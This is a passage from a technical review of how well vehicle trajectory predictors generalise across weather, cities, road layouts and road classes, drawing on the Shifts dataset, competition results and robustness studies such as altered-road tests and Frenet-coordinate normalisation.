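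The standard split uses none of the wet Moscow scenes. This is reasonable for its purpose, which was to test whether models become less certain when they are likely to be wrong. That test doesn't need to separate errors caused by the city from errors caused by the weather, but a study of the effect of rain would.

The split also rules out the remedy, described earlier, of giving the predictor a weather label. A predictor like SWIFT could learn nothing about rain or snow from training scenes that are all dry. Malinin and colleagues intended the tags for analysing results, not for building models.

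### Errors in Moscow and in the new cities

Malinin and colleagues tested two kinds of baseline. Behavioural cloning (BC) uses a recurrent network trained to imitate recorded driving one step at a time. The deep imitative model (DIM) does the same with a more flexible probability distribution. Both take an overhead image, with each pixel covering one square metre, that shows the map and the state of each road user at the last observed moment. The image includes current speeds and accelerations but not the earlier part of each track.

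They tested each kind as a single network and as an ensemble of five. Each network in the ensemble proposes ten paths, all five networks rate every path, and the ensemble keeps the five paths with the best ratings.

*Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) later adapted the transformer HiVT to the same data. This version uses the full five seconds of history and receives the lanes as lines and points. The table gives the errors on the final test for the best of up to five predicted paths.

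| Model | minADE, Moscow | minADE, new cities | Rise | minFDE, Moscow | minFDE, new cities | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC, single | 0.829 m | 1.084 m | 31% | 1.733 m | 2.420 m | 40% |
| BC, ensemble | 0.777 m | 1.014 m | 31% | 1.636 m | 2.278 m | 39% |
| DIM, single | 0.759 m | 0.942 m | 24% | 1.511 m | 1.983 m | 31% |
| DIM, ensemble | 0.728 m | 0.918 m | 26% | 1.493 m | 2.000 m | 34% |
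| HiVT | 0.394 m | 0.473 m | 20% | 0.748 m | 0.968 m | 29% |

Every model did worse in Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv than in Moscow. An ensemble reduced the BC errors by about 6% in both settings, so the percentage rise in error was almost unchanged. Using a better model, HiVT, made a larger difference, as it was more accurate in the new cities than any baseline was in Moscow.

Much of HiVT's advantage disappears when each path's error is weighted by its probability. HiVT's average error is then 1.03 m in Moscow and 1.23 m in the new cities, compared with 1.03 m and 1.30 m for the BC ensemble. This measure can favour bad forecasts, as explained earlier, but the figures in the table apply only if someone has picked out the best path.

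### How much of the rise can be weather

The final test pool has 5,726 wet scenes, but 3,669 of them are in Moscow and unused. The other 2,057 are in the remaining five places. The shifted test uses only two of those places, so at most 2,057 of its 9,939 scenes, or about 21%, are wet.

The true share is probably lower, because Skolkovo and Innopolis have snowy winters and must account for some of the 2,057. If all five places had the same share of wet scenes, the test would include about 1,050, or 11%.

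With a wet share $w$, the average error in the new cities is

$$\bar e=(1-w)\,e_{\text{dry}}+w\,e_{\text{wet}}$$

If the weather caused the whole rise, dry scenes in the new cities would be as easy as dry scenes in Moscow, and $e_{\text{dry}}$ for the single BC model would be 0.829 m. With a wet share of 21%, $e_{\text{wet}}$ would have to be 2.06 m, 2.5 times the dry error. With a wet share of 11%, it would have to be almost four times the dry error.

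Effects that large would be surprising, because in the SWIFT experiments average errors were 12–15% higher in snow than in sunshine, and hard rain raised the error by about 50% at the simulated roundabout. Even a 50% increase in every wet scene would add only 0.09 m here, about a third of the 0.255 m rise, and a 15% increase would add less than 0.03 m. The models in those experiments had trained on bad weather, so a model that hadn't could do worse. Still, the standard test seems to measure mainly the effect of a change of place.

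The errors are averages over vehicles, while the 21% is a share of scenes. The published averages for the whole test set imply that the new cities supply about 20% of the forecasts, although they supply 27% of the scenes. For the single BC model, 0.8 × 0.829 + 0.2 × 1.084 gives the reported overall error of 0.880 m. A scene from the new cities therefore has, on average, about a third fewer scored vehicles than one from Moscow. If wet scenes in the new cities had twice as many scored vehicles as dry ones, up to 34% of the forecasts there could be for wet conditions. Wet errors would then need to be 1.9 times the dry ones to explain the whole rise.

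The development results also suggest that place matters. Compared with Moscow, the single BC model's minADE was 17% higher in the shifted development cities (Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin) and 31% higher in the shifted final test cities (Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv). At most 17% of the shifted development scenes and 21% of the shifted final test scenes are wet, so wet weather may not explain the difference. This evidence is weak because the actual shares could differ by more than these limits do.

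Some of the higher error in the new cities may also come from a different mix of manoeuvres, rather than from differences in how people drive or how roads look. In the training pool, 4.6 million vehicles are tagged as stationary and 5.0 million as moving forward. If stationary vehicles caused no error and made up 45% of the forecasts in Moscow but only 30% in the new cities, the average error would rise by 27%, even if the model predicted moving vehicles equally well in both. Malinin and colleagues don't break down the manoeuvres by city, so we can't tell how much of the actual rise comes from such a difference.

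Researchers could answer part of this without training a new model, because every test scene has a precipitation tag. They could compare dry scenes in Ann Arbor first with dry scenes in Moscow and then with wet scenes in Ann Arbor. Neither Malinin and colleagues nor Wiederer and colleagues report such a breakdown.

### A comparison within Moscow

The wet Moscow scenes that the standard split leaves out allow a better test. The three pools contain 69,236 of them, or about 192 hours of driving. Malinin and colleagues supply software for splitting the data in other ways, so this test needs no new recordings.

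A researcher could take a model trained on dry Moscow scenes and compare its errors on the 26,865 dry and 3,669 wet Moscow scenes in the test pool. The wet scenes total only about ten hours. But if they average as many scored vehicles as the training scenes, about 14.5 per scene, they provide some 53,000 forecasts, far more than the 68 test trajectories of the simulated roundabout.

The next step would be to replace some of the dry training scenes with wet ones and test the new model on the same wet test scenes as before. As in the earlier snow example, this would separate the effect of a lack of wet training data from the difficulty of the wet scenes.

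The wet and dry scenes would still need matching on traffic, manoeuvres, time of day and season. Season matters because the road may be icy in a dry January scene. If drivers are already cautious in dry winter scenes, comparing those with snowfall scenes would show little effect, even if snow on the road changes driving a lot. Eight months also contain a limited number of snowfalls, and scenes from the same snowfall are likely to be similar, so the sample is less varied than you would expect from the number of scenes.

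Even a well-matched comparison would not separate changes in driving behaviour from errors in the model's input. The same onboard perception system produced both the observed tracks and the "true" future paths used for scoring, so falling snow could distort both.

No published study seems to make this comparison, though one may exist. Wiederer and colleagues used the standard split, as did *Forecasting the Past* in 2026, which attributes its success in detecting shifted scenes to new cities and weather together. Navarro and colleagues divided the Waymo data by the number of irrelevant road users, the risk to the self-driving car and the shape of the road network, not by weather.

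### Darkness is already in the training data

The goal of the 2021 competition based on the dataset was to develop models that are robust to changes in location, season, time of day and precipitation, according to its official page, Yandex Research's *Shifts Challenge*. But the standard split holds out only locations and precipitation.

The training pool has 171,867 night scenes, and the standard split leaves 111,594 of the pool's scenes unused. Even if all the unused scenes were at night, the training set would still contain 60,273 night scenes, or 16% of its total. The true share is probably much higher, since night scenes make up 34% of the pool. A model trained on the standard split is therefore trained on many night scenes, and its errors in Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv provide almost no evidence of how it would perform in darkness without that training.

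The same calculation for winter gives at least 175,863 training scenes, or 45% of the set. These models have probably learned something about driving on snowy roads, although none of their training scenes has falling snow.

To test the effect of darkness, researchers could train a model on dry daylight scenes from Moscow and test it on dry night scenes from the same city. They would also need to match the seasons, because Moscow's nights are longer in winter, so night scenes are more likely to come from that season.

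### Which scenes Yandex kept

Yandex chose the 600,000 scenes from a much larger collection. It oversampled scenes in which its own predictor had made mistakes and places where its cars drove less often. Average errors on Shifts are therefore probably higher than in ordinary driving, and the share of wet scenes does not reliably indicate how often a car encounters rain or snow.

Selecting for mistakes can also distort a comparison of wet and dry scenes. Suppose Yandex's predictor erred in 10% of dry scenes and 20% of wet ones, and that Yandex kept every scene with a mistake but only a fifth of the others. In the resulting dataset, 36% of dry scenes and 56% of wet scenes would contain a mistake. The ratio between wet and dry would fall from 2 to about 1.6, while the gap would grow from 10 to 20 percentage points. The dataset would then understate the effect of weather if a researcher reported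 the ratio, and exaggerate it if they reported the gap.

Yandex also removed scenes in which it detected any failure of an onboard system, because the tracks might be unreliable, and scenes with physically impossible tracks, such as those with unrealistic acceleration or colliding vehicles. The dataset therefore probably excludes scenes where heavy snow blocked a sensor and triggered a fault, or where a tracker swapped two cars and made them jump sideways.

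The scoring rules add a similar filter. Malinin and colleagues score only vehicles with all 25 future positions recorded, and they note that occlusions or perception faults leave some positions missing. If the sensors lose a car in heavy rain two seconds into the forecast, that car is not scored.

These exclusions make the recorded paths more trustworthy, but they remove many of the cases in which bad weather degrades the inputs most. A small difference between wet and dry Moscow scenes would therefore be some evidence about how weather changes driving while the sensors still work, but it would not show that prediction is safe in a snowstorm.

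### The 2021 competition

According to Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge*, 17 teams and individuals reached the final phase of the competition, which also had tracks for weather forecasting and machine translation. Entrants received the final test scenes without their tags, so they did not know which scenes were wet. The organisers ranked vehicle prediction models by a score that combines the size of a model's errors with how well it identifies its own bad predictions.

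The table gives the errors on the full test set, which combines Moscow and the new cities. HOME received an honourable mention and has no official rank.

| Entry | Ranking score (lower is better) | minADE | minFDE | Probability-weighted ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC ensemble (baseline) | 10.57 | 0.824 m | 1.764 m | 1.082 m |
| SBteam (1st) | 2.57 | 0.526 m | 1.016 m | 1.850 m |
| Alexey & Dmitry (2nd) | 2.62 | 0.495 m | 0.936 m | 1.326 m |
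| NTU CMLab Mira (3rd) | 8.64 | 0.799 m | 1.719 m | 1.017 m |
| HOME | 3.45 | 0.54 m | 1.07 m | not reported |

*Transformer based trajectory prediction* (Postnikov, Gamayunov and Ferrer, 2021) describes SBteam's entry, which starts from the same kind of overhead image as the baselines. It cuts the image into patches and uses a transformer to relate them. A second transformer then produces five paths with probabilities. The runner-up was slightly more accurate, but SBteam won because its model was better at estimating its own errors.

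*Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset* (Pustynnikov and Eremeev, 2021) describes the runner-up model, which represents lanes, crossings and past tracks as lines of connected points. A graph network summarises each line, relates the lines to one another and passes the result to a transformer. Pustynnikov and Eremeev used only half the training data and a single graphics card. A version without the final transformer had a minADE of 0.514 m, so the transformer accounts for little of the improvement over the baseline.

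The improvement more likely came from training the models to output several distinct paths, which both leading teams did. The baselines instead sample from a distribution with a single peak at each step, which poorly fits a junction where cars may turn either way. Forecasting several paths helps in any weather, and neither team's model had a weather input.

*3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge* (Tseng, Lin and colleagues, 2021) improved the BC baseline with a different image network and an attention layer, and also added distance errors to the training objective. Which entry looks best depends heavily on the measure. This entry had the lowest probability-weighted error in the table, but its minADE was only 3% below the baseline's. SBteam's minADE was 36% below the baseline's, while its weighted error was 71% above it.

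The competition results are even less informative about weather than the shifted test, because about 80% of the forecasts in the full test set are for dry Moscow scenes. If a model's error doubled in the new cities, its average error on the full set would be only 20% higher than in Moscow alone. Of the three ranked teams, only Tseng and colleagues reported separate errors for Moscow and elsewhere, and only on the development data. Their improved model's average error was 1.139 m in Moscow and 8% higher elsewhere, at 1.227 m. The baseline they started from was less accurate in both, but its error was lower outside Moscow (1.519 m) than in Moscow (1.632 m).

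In *Uncertainty estimation for Cross-dataset performance in Trajectory prediction*, the HOME team (Gilles, Sabatini and colleagues, 2022) later tested how well two recent models transfer between Argoverse, nuScenes, Interaction and Shifts. Moving between datasets simultaneously changes the roads, the sensors and the way the tracks were made, so the effect of weather is even harder to isolate than in the standard Shifts test.

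## How road layout and road type affect predictions

On the Shifts dataset, models' errors were 20–31% larger in new cities than in Moscow, and weather probably explains little of the increase. A new city changes several things about the roads at once. One is geometry, meaning the shape of the lanes and how they connect, in curves, junctions and roundabouts. Another is road class (motorway, city street or country road), which affects speeds and manoeuvres. Local rules determine who has right of way and which side people drive on. The map format can also differ, since one map may describe a junction by its lane centre lines and another only by the outline of the drivable area.

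Public datasets cover only part of this variety. *CAMNet* (2025), which presents a predictor trained on Argoverse 2, notes that roads outside the United States can be very different from those in that dataset.

### How a model can miss a bend on its map

Continuing a car's past track gives a good forecast when the car is already in a bend, because the track curves too. This also tends to work on a straight road, since the road usually stays straight for the next few seconds. The map matters most when the road is about to change direction and the car hasn't yet begun to turn.

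Moments when a forecast needs the map to stay on the road are fairly rare in the data. In *Stay on Track*, Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues (2023) tested a simple rule that extends each car's motion at a few fixed accelerations without using the map. On the first Argoverse dataset, its forecasts left the road with a probability of only 14.5%. A neural network trained on the same data can therefore do well on most scenes by relying on past motion.

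For the remaining scenes, the network can learn the bends typical of its training city and how drivers approach them. If most sharp turns there are right angles at junctions, it may learn to predict a right-angle turn when a car slows near a junction. Forecasts based on such patterns match those from a general rule that cars follow their lane, until the road has an unfamiliar shape. If a car travels at 10 m/s and follows a bend of 20 m radius that starts 5 m ahead, a straight forecast is 15 m from the car's true position after three seconds.

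*Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2020) trained several models on data from real roads in one city and tested them in another with more unusual road shapes, where all of them did worse. In one example, two of the models predicted that the car would continue its existing motion where the road curved away.

The usual training method adds to the problem by correcting only the predicted path closest to the true one, so the other paths can leave the road without penalty. Rahimi and Alahi (2024), in *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, added a penalty for every path that left the drivable area. On Argoverse 2, the off-road score of the transformer Wayformer fell from 0.68 to 0.28, while its minADE stayed at 0.87 m. A good minADE is therefore little evidence that all the predicted paths stay on the road.

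### Bending the road ahead

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, tested this weakness by altering the roads in the first Argoverse dataset. They moved each map point, at distance $s_x$ ahead of the car and $s_y$ to the side, to

$$\tilde{s}=\big(s_x,\; s_y+f(s_x-b)\big)$$

where $b$ is 5 m and $f$ is zero for negative values. The road therefore keeps its shape behind the car and for the first 5 m ahead. For a single turn, the sideways shift is $f(u)=\alpha_2u^{\alpha_3}$ up to a distance $\alpha_1$, after which the road continues straight in its new direction. With the paper's example values ($\alpha_1=10$, $\alpha_2=0.002$, $\alpha_3=3$), the road has moved 2 m sideways after 10 m and continues at an angle of 31°. The other two alterations were a pair of opposite turns and a road that ripples from side to side.

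For each scene and model, the researchers searched through variants of these bends and kept the one that put the most predicted points off the road. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the scored path had at least one point off the road.

| Model | Original road | Single turn | Double turn | Ripple | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 1 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 66 |
| WIMP | 1 | 46 | 50 | 58 | 63 |
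| DATF | 2 | 77 | 76 | 80 | 82 |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are worst cases, so they don't estimate how often a model would fail on a randomly chosen bend. The measure also counts small departures from the road. On average, 23% of LaneGCN's predicted points were off the road in the worst scenes.

Bahari and colleagues checked whether the altered scenes were plausible. They lowered a car's speed whenever it was too high for the tightest part of the bend, using the friction limit $\sqrt{\mu g r}$ with $\mu=0.7$. The lane follower, which obeys vehicle physics, then stayed on the road almost every time. To find out whether such roads exist, they searched 20,000 map squares from each of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for those most similar to the altered scenes. They show examples of LaneGCN predicting paths off the road in all four places but give no failure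 rate.

The speeds may still be unrealistic. Few drivers corner at the limit of their tyres, and a driver approaching a sharp bend would normally have begun to brake. The altered tracks are physically possible but may lack the braking that would signal a bend, so part of the failure rate could come from tracks that don't suit the road.

Retraining LaneGCN for ten more passes through a mixture of original and altered scenes helped, but its predictions still left the road in 46% of the worst cases, down from 66%. Its errors on the original scenes did not change. On the gentlest bends, the rate of leaving the road fell only from 8% to 7%. The same three formulas produced the altered scenes for both retraining and testing, so the benefit could be smaller on other road shapes.

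Later studies found the same weakness in other models. Hallgarten and colleagues repeated the test with LaneGCN and MultiPath++ and saw that the forecasts hardly changed when the road did. They also removed past motion from the input, which raised LaneGCN's minADE on ordinary scenes from 0.65 m to 0.98 m. Rahimi and Alahi tested Wayformer and AutoBots, and adding penalties during training reduced off-road errors on altered roads by 37%.

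Predictors do use maps. *VectorMapNet* (2022) found that even a map built from sensor data greatly improved forecasts compared with past tracks alone, and adding a map cut the error of Ettinger and colleagues' LSTM by about 40%. These averages come mostly from familiar kinds of road, so a model can gain a lot from the map there and still fail to follow it round an unfamiliar bend.

### Testing on road layouts left out of training

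Artificial bends are a severe test, and real layouts that a model has never encountered may be less difficult. In ControlledShifts, published in August 2026, Navarro and colleagues tested this with about 45,000 Waymo scenarios. They converted each map into a graph of connected road pieces and summarised it with NetLSD, a method based on how heat would spread through the graph:

$$h(t)=\sum_j e^{-t\lambda_j}$$

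Here $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records which pieces connect. At small $t$, the heat has spread only to neighbouring pieces, so $h$ describes local structure, while at large $t$, $h$ describes the whole network.

The researchers grouped the summaries into ten clusters and held out the most distinct clusters for testing. A random split would have put similar layouts in both the training and test sets. The table gives the minFDE on familiar and held-out layouts. Naive is the simple model described earlier, which does not use the map or neighbours as input.

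| Model | Parameters | Familiar layouts | Held-out layouts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.6 million | 8.04 m | 7.68 m | −4.6% |
| AutoBot | 1.5 million | 2.53 m | 3.46 m | +36.6% |
| SceneTransformer | 7.6 million | 3.88 m | 4.56 m | +17.5% |
| Wayformer | 15.1 million | 2.72 m | 2.93 m | +8.0% |
| MTR | 27.2 million | 3.24 m | 3.49 m | +7.6% |

The mean change is 13% across all five models and 17% without Naive, which does not use a map. When Navarro and colleagues split the same scenarios at random, the mean gap was under 1%.

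Among the four models, the larger ones lost less accuracy on the new layouts, but the models also differ in design, and the researchers trained each only once per benchmark. AutoBot's result is hard to interpret because its average error on familiar layouts (2.36 m) is almost as large as its final error, although errors normally grow along the path.

The held-out roads were mostly long, straight corridors with few crossings, which made them simpler than the dense networks of junctions in the training set. Naive's error was lower on the held-out roads, which suggests that their traffic was no harder to predict from past motion. The other models still became less accurate, so the more likely cause is that they had learned relationships between maps and movement that suit dense networks and carry over poorly to sparse ones.

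A direct check would be to score the models trained on the random split, which included such corridors, on the same held-out roads. Navarro and colleagues don't report those scores. Their results also can't show how well models trained on simple roads predict trajectories on complicated ones, which matters to a company that wants to expand from wide suburban roads to an old city centre.

The test also covers a different part of road geometry from Bahari and colleagues' altered-road experiment, which changed the curves but kept the connections. NetLSD describes connections, so a bend that leaves them unchanged should barely affect it.

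### Quality and stability scores

Navarro and colleagues give each model two scores. Both compare its errors with a reference, on familiar (seen) and held-out (unseen) scenes:

$$r=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m}\sqrt{\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{seen}}}{m^{\text{model}}_{\text{seen}}}\cdot\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{unseen}}}{m^{\text{model}}_{\text{unseen}}}}$$

The sum runs over five measures $m$: minADE, minFDE, Brier-FDE, miss rate and collision rate. The reference for quality is Naive on the same scenes, and the reference for stability is the same model trained and tested on the random split. A score above 1 means the model performs better than the reference.

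For example, Wayformer's quality for minFDE on the road-layout benchmark is √(8.04/2.72 × 7.68/2.93), or 2.78. Its errors on the random split were 2.31 m and 2.33 m, so its stability is √(2.31/2.72 × 2.33/2.93), or 0.82. Averaged over all five measures, its quality is 2.02 and its stability is 0.89.

The overall scores average this benchmark with two others, one that holds out the riskiest scenes and one that removes irrelevant road users from crowded scenes. Averaging the published scores gives these results:

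| Model | Overall quality | Overall stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The stability ranking is nearly the reverse of the quality ranking, partly because a weak predictor such as Naive has little accuracy to lose. The stability score also compares each model with its own past performance, which is a stricter standard for an accurate model than for a poor one. Navarro and colleagues note that the formulas don't force this reversal, since one model could lead on both scores.

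The reversal also depends heavily on one odd result, Naive's stability of 1.19 on the road-layout benchmark. On the other two benchmarks its stability is 0.95, below the averages of MTR, Wayformer and SceneTransformer. Naive's final error was about 10.6 m on the random split but about 8 m on both the familiar and the held-out layouts. The single training run may have gone better. An easier mix of scenes can't explain the drop, because those two groups together contain the same scenarios as the random split. Because Naive is the reference for quality, its good result also lowers every other model's quality score on this benchmark.

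A model can also have a higher stability score despite a larger percentage increase in error. On the road-layout benchmark, AutoBot scores 0.92 and Wayformer 0.89, although AutoBot's final error rose by 36.6% and Wayformer's by 8.0%. The score also counts errors on familiar layouts, where Wayformer's final error was already 18% higher than on the random split.

### Roundabouts

Roundabouts combine a continuous curve with frequent merging and several possible exits, usually without traffic lights. According to *ROSA* (2026), which uses trajectory prediction to advise drivers on speed, models that cover both vehicles and vulnerable road users tend to do worse at roundabouts than at intersections.

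In *Predicting Vehicles Trajectories in Urban Scenarios with Transformer Networks and Augmented Information*, Quintanar, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues (2021) measured how much a model's error depends on whether its training data includes the roundabout where it is tested. Their transformer predicted a single path over 4.8 seconds from each vehicle's own track, without a map. On rounD, a dataset of German drone recordings, its average error was 6.6–6.7 m at a roundabout left out of training, compared with 1.9 m when the training set included recordings from every site.

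Without a map, the model cannot locate the exits of a new roundabout. At a roundabout in its training data, it could learn the exits from the tracks alone, because a car's direction of travel indicates its position on the circle. The large difference may therefore reflect learning the layout of a particular roundabout more than learning how cars drive at roundabouts in general. A model trained on German intersections had an error of 5.9 m on rounD, lower than that of the models trained on other roundabouts in the same dataset, which supports this interpretation.

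The uneven amount of data across layouts could also affect the results. About 61% of rounD comes from one layout, according to the counts in *Exploring Round Dataset for Domain Generalization in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024), so leaving that site out removes most of the training data. The same paper reports results for four models, each trained on a different layout. Two of these layouts differ only in size and orientation, yet the average error on one was 0.16 for the model trained on it and 0.79 for the model trained on the other. The forecasts covered only one second, so this is weak evidence about the longer forecasts a planner needs.

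A fairer test would use more roundabouts and give the model a map. The drone dataset *openDD* (2020) has suitable splits. One reserves a roundabout for testing, and a harder version also leaves the most similar layout out of training. The simulation by Zhou and colleagues is unsuitable because it varies weather and traffic at a single roundabout.

### Which moments at an intersection are hardest

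In *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for features associated with large prediction errors at a signal-controlled intersection in Tianjin, China. They forecast three seconds ahead using GRIP++, a graph network that models interactions between road users. They then measured the rank correlation between each feature and the error, and trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the error from all the features.

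Change in speed was most strongly linked to prediction error, followed by speed itself and then change in direction. Errors were larger for turning vehicles than for those going straight, and largest for right turns. Shao and colleagues suggest that right-turning vehicles move faster because traffic lights and other road users hold them up less. U-turns caused little error, probably because drivers make them slowly.

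Errors were also larger inside the intersection and just before a vehicle entered it, when its driver still had several options. They were smaller on the approach and after the exit, where vehicles mostly follow a lane. Drivers who ran a red or yellow light were harder to predict.

The number and closeness of other road users barely correlated with error (between −0.2 and 0.2). This seems to conflict with the simulated roundabout, where error doubled from the sparsest to the densest traffic, possibly because dense traffic at a signal includes many vehicles waiting for green, which are easy to predict. The effect of neighbours may also appear in the figures as braking.

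These findings are more useful for explaining errors than for warning of them. Features of the future path were more strongly linked to error than features of the past path, and a car can't know in advance that another driver will brake hard.

Shao and colleagues also trained models at five other intersections, four in the United States and one in Bulgaria, and tested them in Tianjin. A single network trained in Tianjin had an average error of 0.41 m there. Networks trained elsewhere had errors 95–265% higher, or about 0.8–1.5 m. Besides layout, the sites differ in factors such as signals, driving habits and the amount of data. The Bulgarian data come from roadside cameras and may be noisier than drone data. *UniTraj* (2024) avoided some of these differences by comparing cities within one dataset, and still found a gap between them.

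### Between motorways and city streets

In *Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation*, Lu, Zhan and colleagues (2022) trained the graph network VectorNet at one site at a time and tested it at others. The model used a map and one second of past motion to predict the next three seconds. The table gives miss rates for three of their six sites.

| Training site | Tested on expressway | Tested at roundabout | Tested at intersection |
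|---|---|---|---|
| Expressway, China | 10% | 72% | 89% |
| Roundabout, US | 28% | 21% | 53% |
| Intersection, US | 79% | 62% | 27% |

The model trained on the expressway did badly in town, as one would expect. The model trained at the intersection also did badly on the expressway, even though there are fewer manoeuvres to choose from there. ControlledShifts also found that simpler roads were not necessarily easier for a model trained on complicated ones.

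To find out why, Lu and colleagues replaced the models' inputs with noise, then gradually restored them to estimate how much each input contributed to accuracy at the intersection. For the model trained on the expressway, the vehicle's own track contributed 68%, other road users 28% and the map 4%. For the model trained at the roundabout, the shares were 58%, 26% and 16%. Expressway lanes are predictable, so training on them does little to teach a model to use the map.

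Road class explains only part of the differences, because each model was trained at a single site. A model trained on an expressway's main lanes had a miss rate of 72% on the same expressway's slip road, which is on the same map. At the intersection in the table, a model trained at another US intersection had a miss rate of 64%, compared with 53% for the roundabout model. The paper's distance errors are also too small to be consistent with its miss rates. The roundabout model missed 21% of the time at its own site, and a miss is a final error above a limit of at least 1 m, so the mean final error should be at least 0.21 m, but the paper reports 0.09 m. The ranking of the models is therefore more reliable than the size of the differences between them.

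Some studies report smaller prediction errors on motorways than on other roads, while others report larger ones. Quintanar and colleagues' model had an average error of 1.2 m on German motorways, compared with 1.9 m at familiar roundabouts. Li and colleagues found a final error more than twice as large on highways as on urban roads. Speed can account for much of the larger highway error. Misjudging speed by 5% puts a forecast 7.5 m off after five seconds at 30 m/s, but only 2 m off at 8 m/s. Most of the motorway error in that example is along the lane, so the forecast still places the car in the correct lane.

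### Rural roads, map formats and local rules

Evidence on rural roads is scarce. *LIDAR data based Segmentation and Localization using Open Street Maps* (2022) reports that common driving datasets contain little or no rural data, and that rural roads may lack the kerbs and lane markings that show where a city road ends. *Boreas Road Trip* (2026) adds recordings from forest and farm routes, where much of the road is dirt or gravel and speed limits reach 80 km/h. On half of the farm drives, the recording car followed another vehicle that raised clouds of dust. But the paper presents these routes as a challenge for detection and localisation, which come before prediction.

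The closest tests of prediction away from marked roads cover special cases. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving with Topometric Map* (2021) works on unpaved rural roads with a rough map drawn from satellite images, but it predicts the path the self-driving vehicle itself should take. *Multimodal Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving on Unstructured Roads* (2024) forecasts the movement of pickups and mining trucks at two open-pit mines. Its map uses polygons to mark where vehicles can drive and has no lanes. The data total 16,104 frames at two per second, a little over two hours if each frame is a separate moment. The tracks come from the vehicles' own positioning systems, so they don't contain the errors a self-driving car would make when observing a truck through dust.

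A less detailed map does not necessarily make predictions much worse. *OSM vs HD Maps* (2023) replaced the HD map with OpenStreetMap, a free street map, and narrowed the gap to models with HD maps on Argoverse 2. However, that model was trained with the simpler map, and a model may not use a map format correctly if it was trained only on a different one. Lu and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied a model trained on expressways to intersections. Stop lines and the virtual lane lines inside the intersection strongly influenced its forecasts, although the model had never learned how they relate to a car's path.

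Local rules are the least studied of these differences. A map with lane directions shows which side people drive on, but the map contents listed for Argoverse 2 don't include who has priority or whether drivers may turn right on red. A model has to learn such rules from the traffic in its training cities. If two junctions have the same layout and the same tracks but different priority rules, a model without that information must give the same forecast for both. Tests between countries include this effect but mix it with differences in layout, driving habits and recording equipment.

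## Methods for carrying predictions over to new places and conditions

Researchers have tried four ways to make a predictor work outside the cities it was trained on: changing how it represents roads and paths, training it on more varied recordings, basing its forecasts on causes that should be the same everywhere, and letting it keep learning while the car drives. They have nearly always tested these methods by moving a model to another dataset, city or road shape. Only one study below, on adapting a camera-based planner, tests weather or light directly.

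### Measuring positions along the lane

In ordinary map coordinates, a car that travels 15 m around a bend of 20 m radius ends up 13.6 m ahead and 5.4 m to the side. On a straight road it would end up 15 m ahead. Frenet coordinates remove this difference by recording the distance $s$ travelled along the lane's centre line and the sideways offset $d$ from it. In both cases the car then moves from $(s, d) = (0, 0)$ to $(15, 0)$, so a model trained mostly on straight roads no longer has to learn the bend separately.

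Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023), in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*, convert tracks this way before a model receives them. They first have to decide which centre line the car is following. For each candidate line $j$, they find the nearest point $\tilde{x}^j_t$ on it to each past position $x_t$ and compute

$$S_j=\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\lVert x_t-\tilde{x}^j_t\rVert\right]^{-1}+\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\lVert x_t-(\tilde{x}^j_t+\Delta^j)\rVert\right]^{-1}$$

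where $\Delta^j$ shifts the line sideways to pass through the car's current position. The first term is high for a line close to the track, and the second for a line of the same shape. The line with the highest total becomes the reference.

To test the method, they sorted the first Argoverse dataset into ten clusters by features such as lane angle, then trained on seven clusters and held out the other three. The table gives the minADE in metres for three-second forecasts.

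| Model | Familiar roads | New roads | Familiar roads, Frenét | New roads, Frenét |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour with map | 0.63 | 1.97 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| LSTM with map | 2.09 | 2.26 | 2.09 | 2.11 |
| WIMP | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| LaneGCN | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| HiVT | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Changing the coordinates cut the rise in error on new roads from 7–12% to under 2% for the three strongest models. This shows that the new roads weren't much harder in themselves, since the same models could then predict them almost as well as familiar ones. On familiar roads, the change raised error only slightly for the strong models but by 31% for the nearest-neighbour method. These results concern only road shape, as the test did not separate scenes by weather or light.

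The method assumes that drivers move relative to their lane in the same way whatever the lane's shape. That is only roughly true, because drivers slow down for bends, and how much they need to slow depends on grip. Lane-relative coordinates remove the road's curvature, so a model can't anticipate the slowing unless it receives the curvature separately.

The method is also weak at junctions. If a car can go straight on or turn right from the same lane, the two centre lines coincide up to the junction and get the same score, so the method chooses between them arbitrarily. If it picks the straight line and the car turns, the turn appears as a large sideways offset from that line and the method loses its advantage. Snow could cause a similar problem where it hides the lanes and drivers stop following them.

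### Describing tracks and lanes as polynomials

Datasets can store similar roads in different formats. Argoverse 2 stores a straight lane as its two endpoints, whereas Waymo stores a series of points along it. A network that takes lists of points as input may treat the two formats as different kinds of road.

Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*, replaced the lists with smooth curves:

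$$c(\tau)=\sum_{n=0}^{N}\binom{N}{n}\tau^n(1-\tau)^{N-n}\,w_n$$

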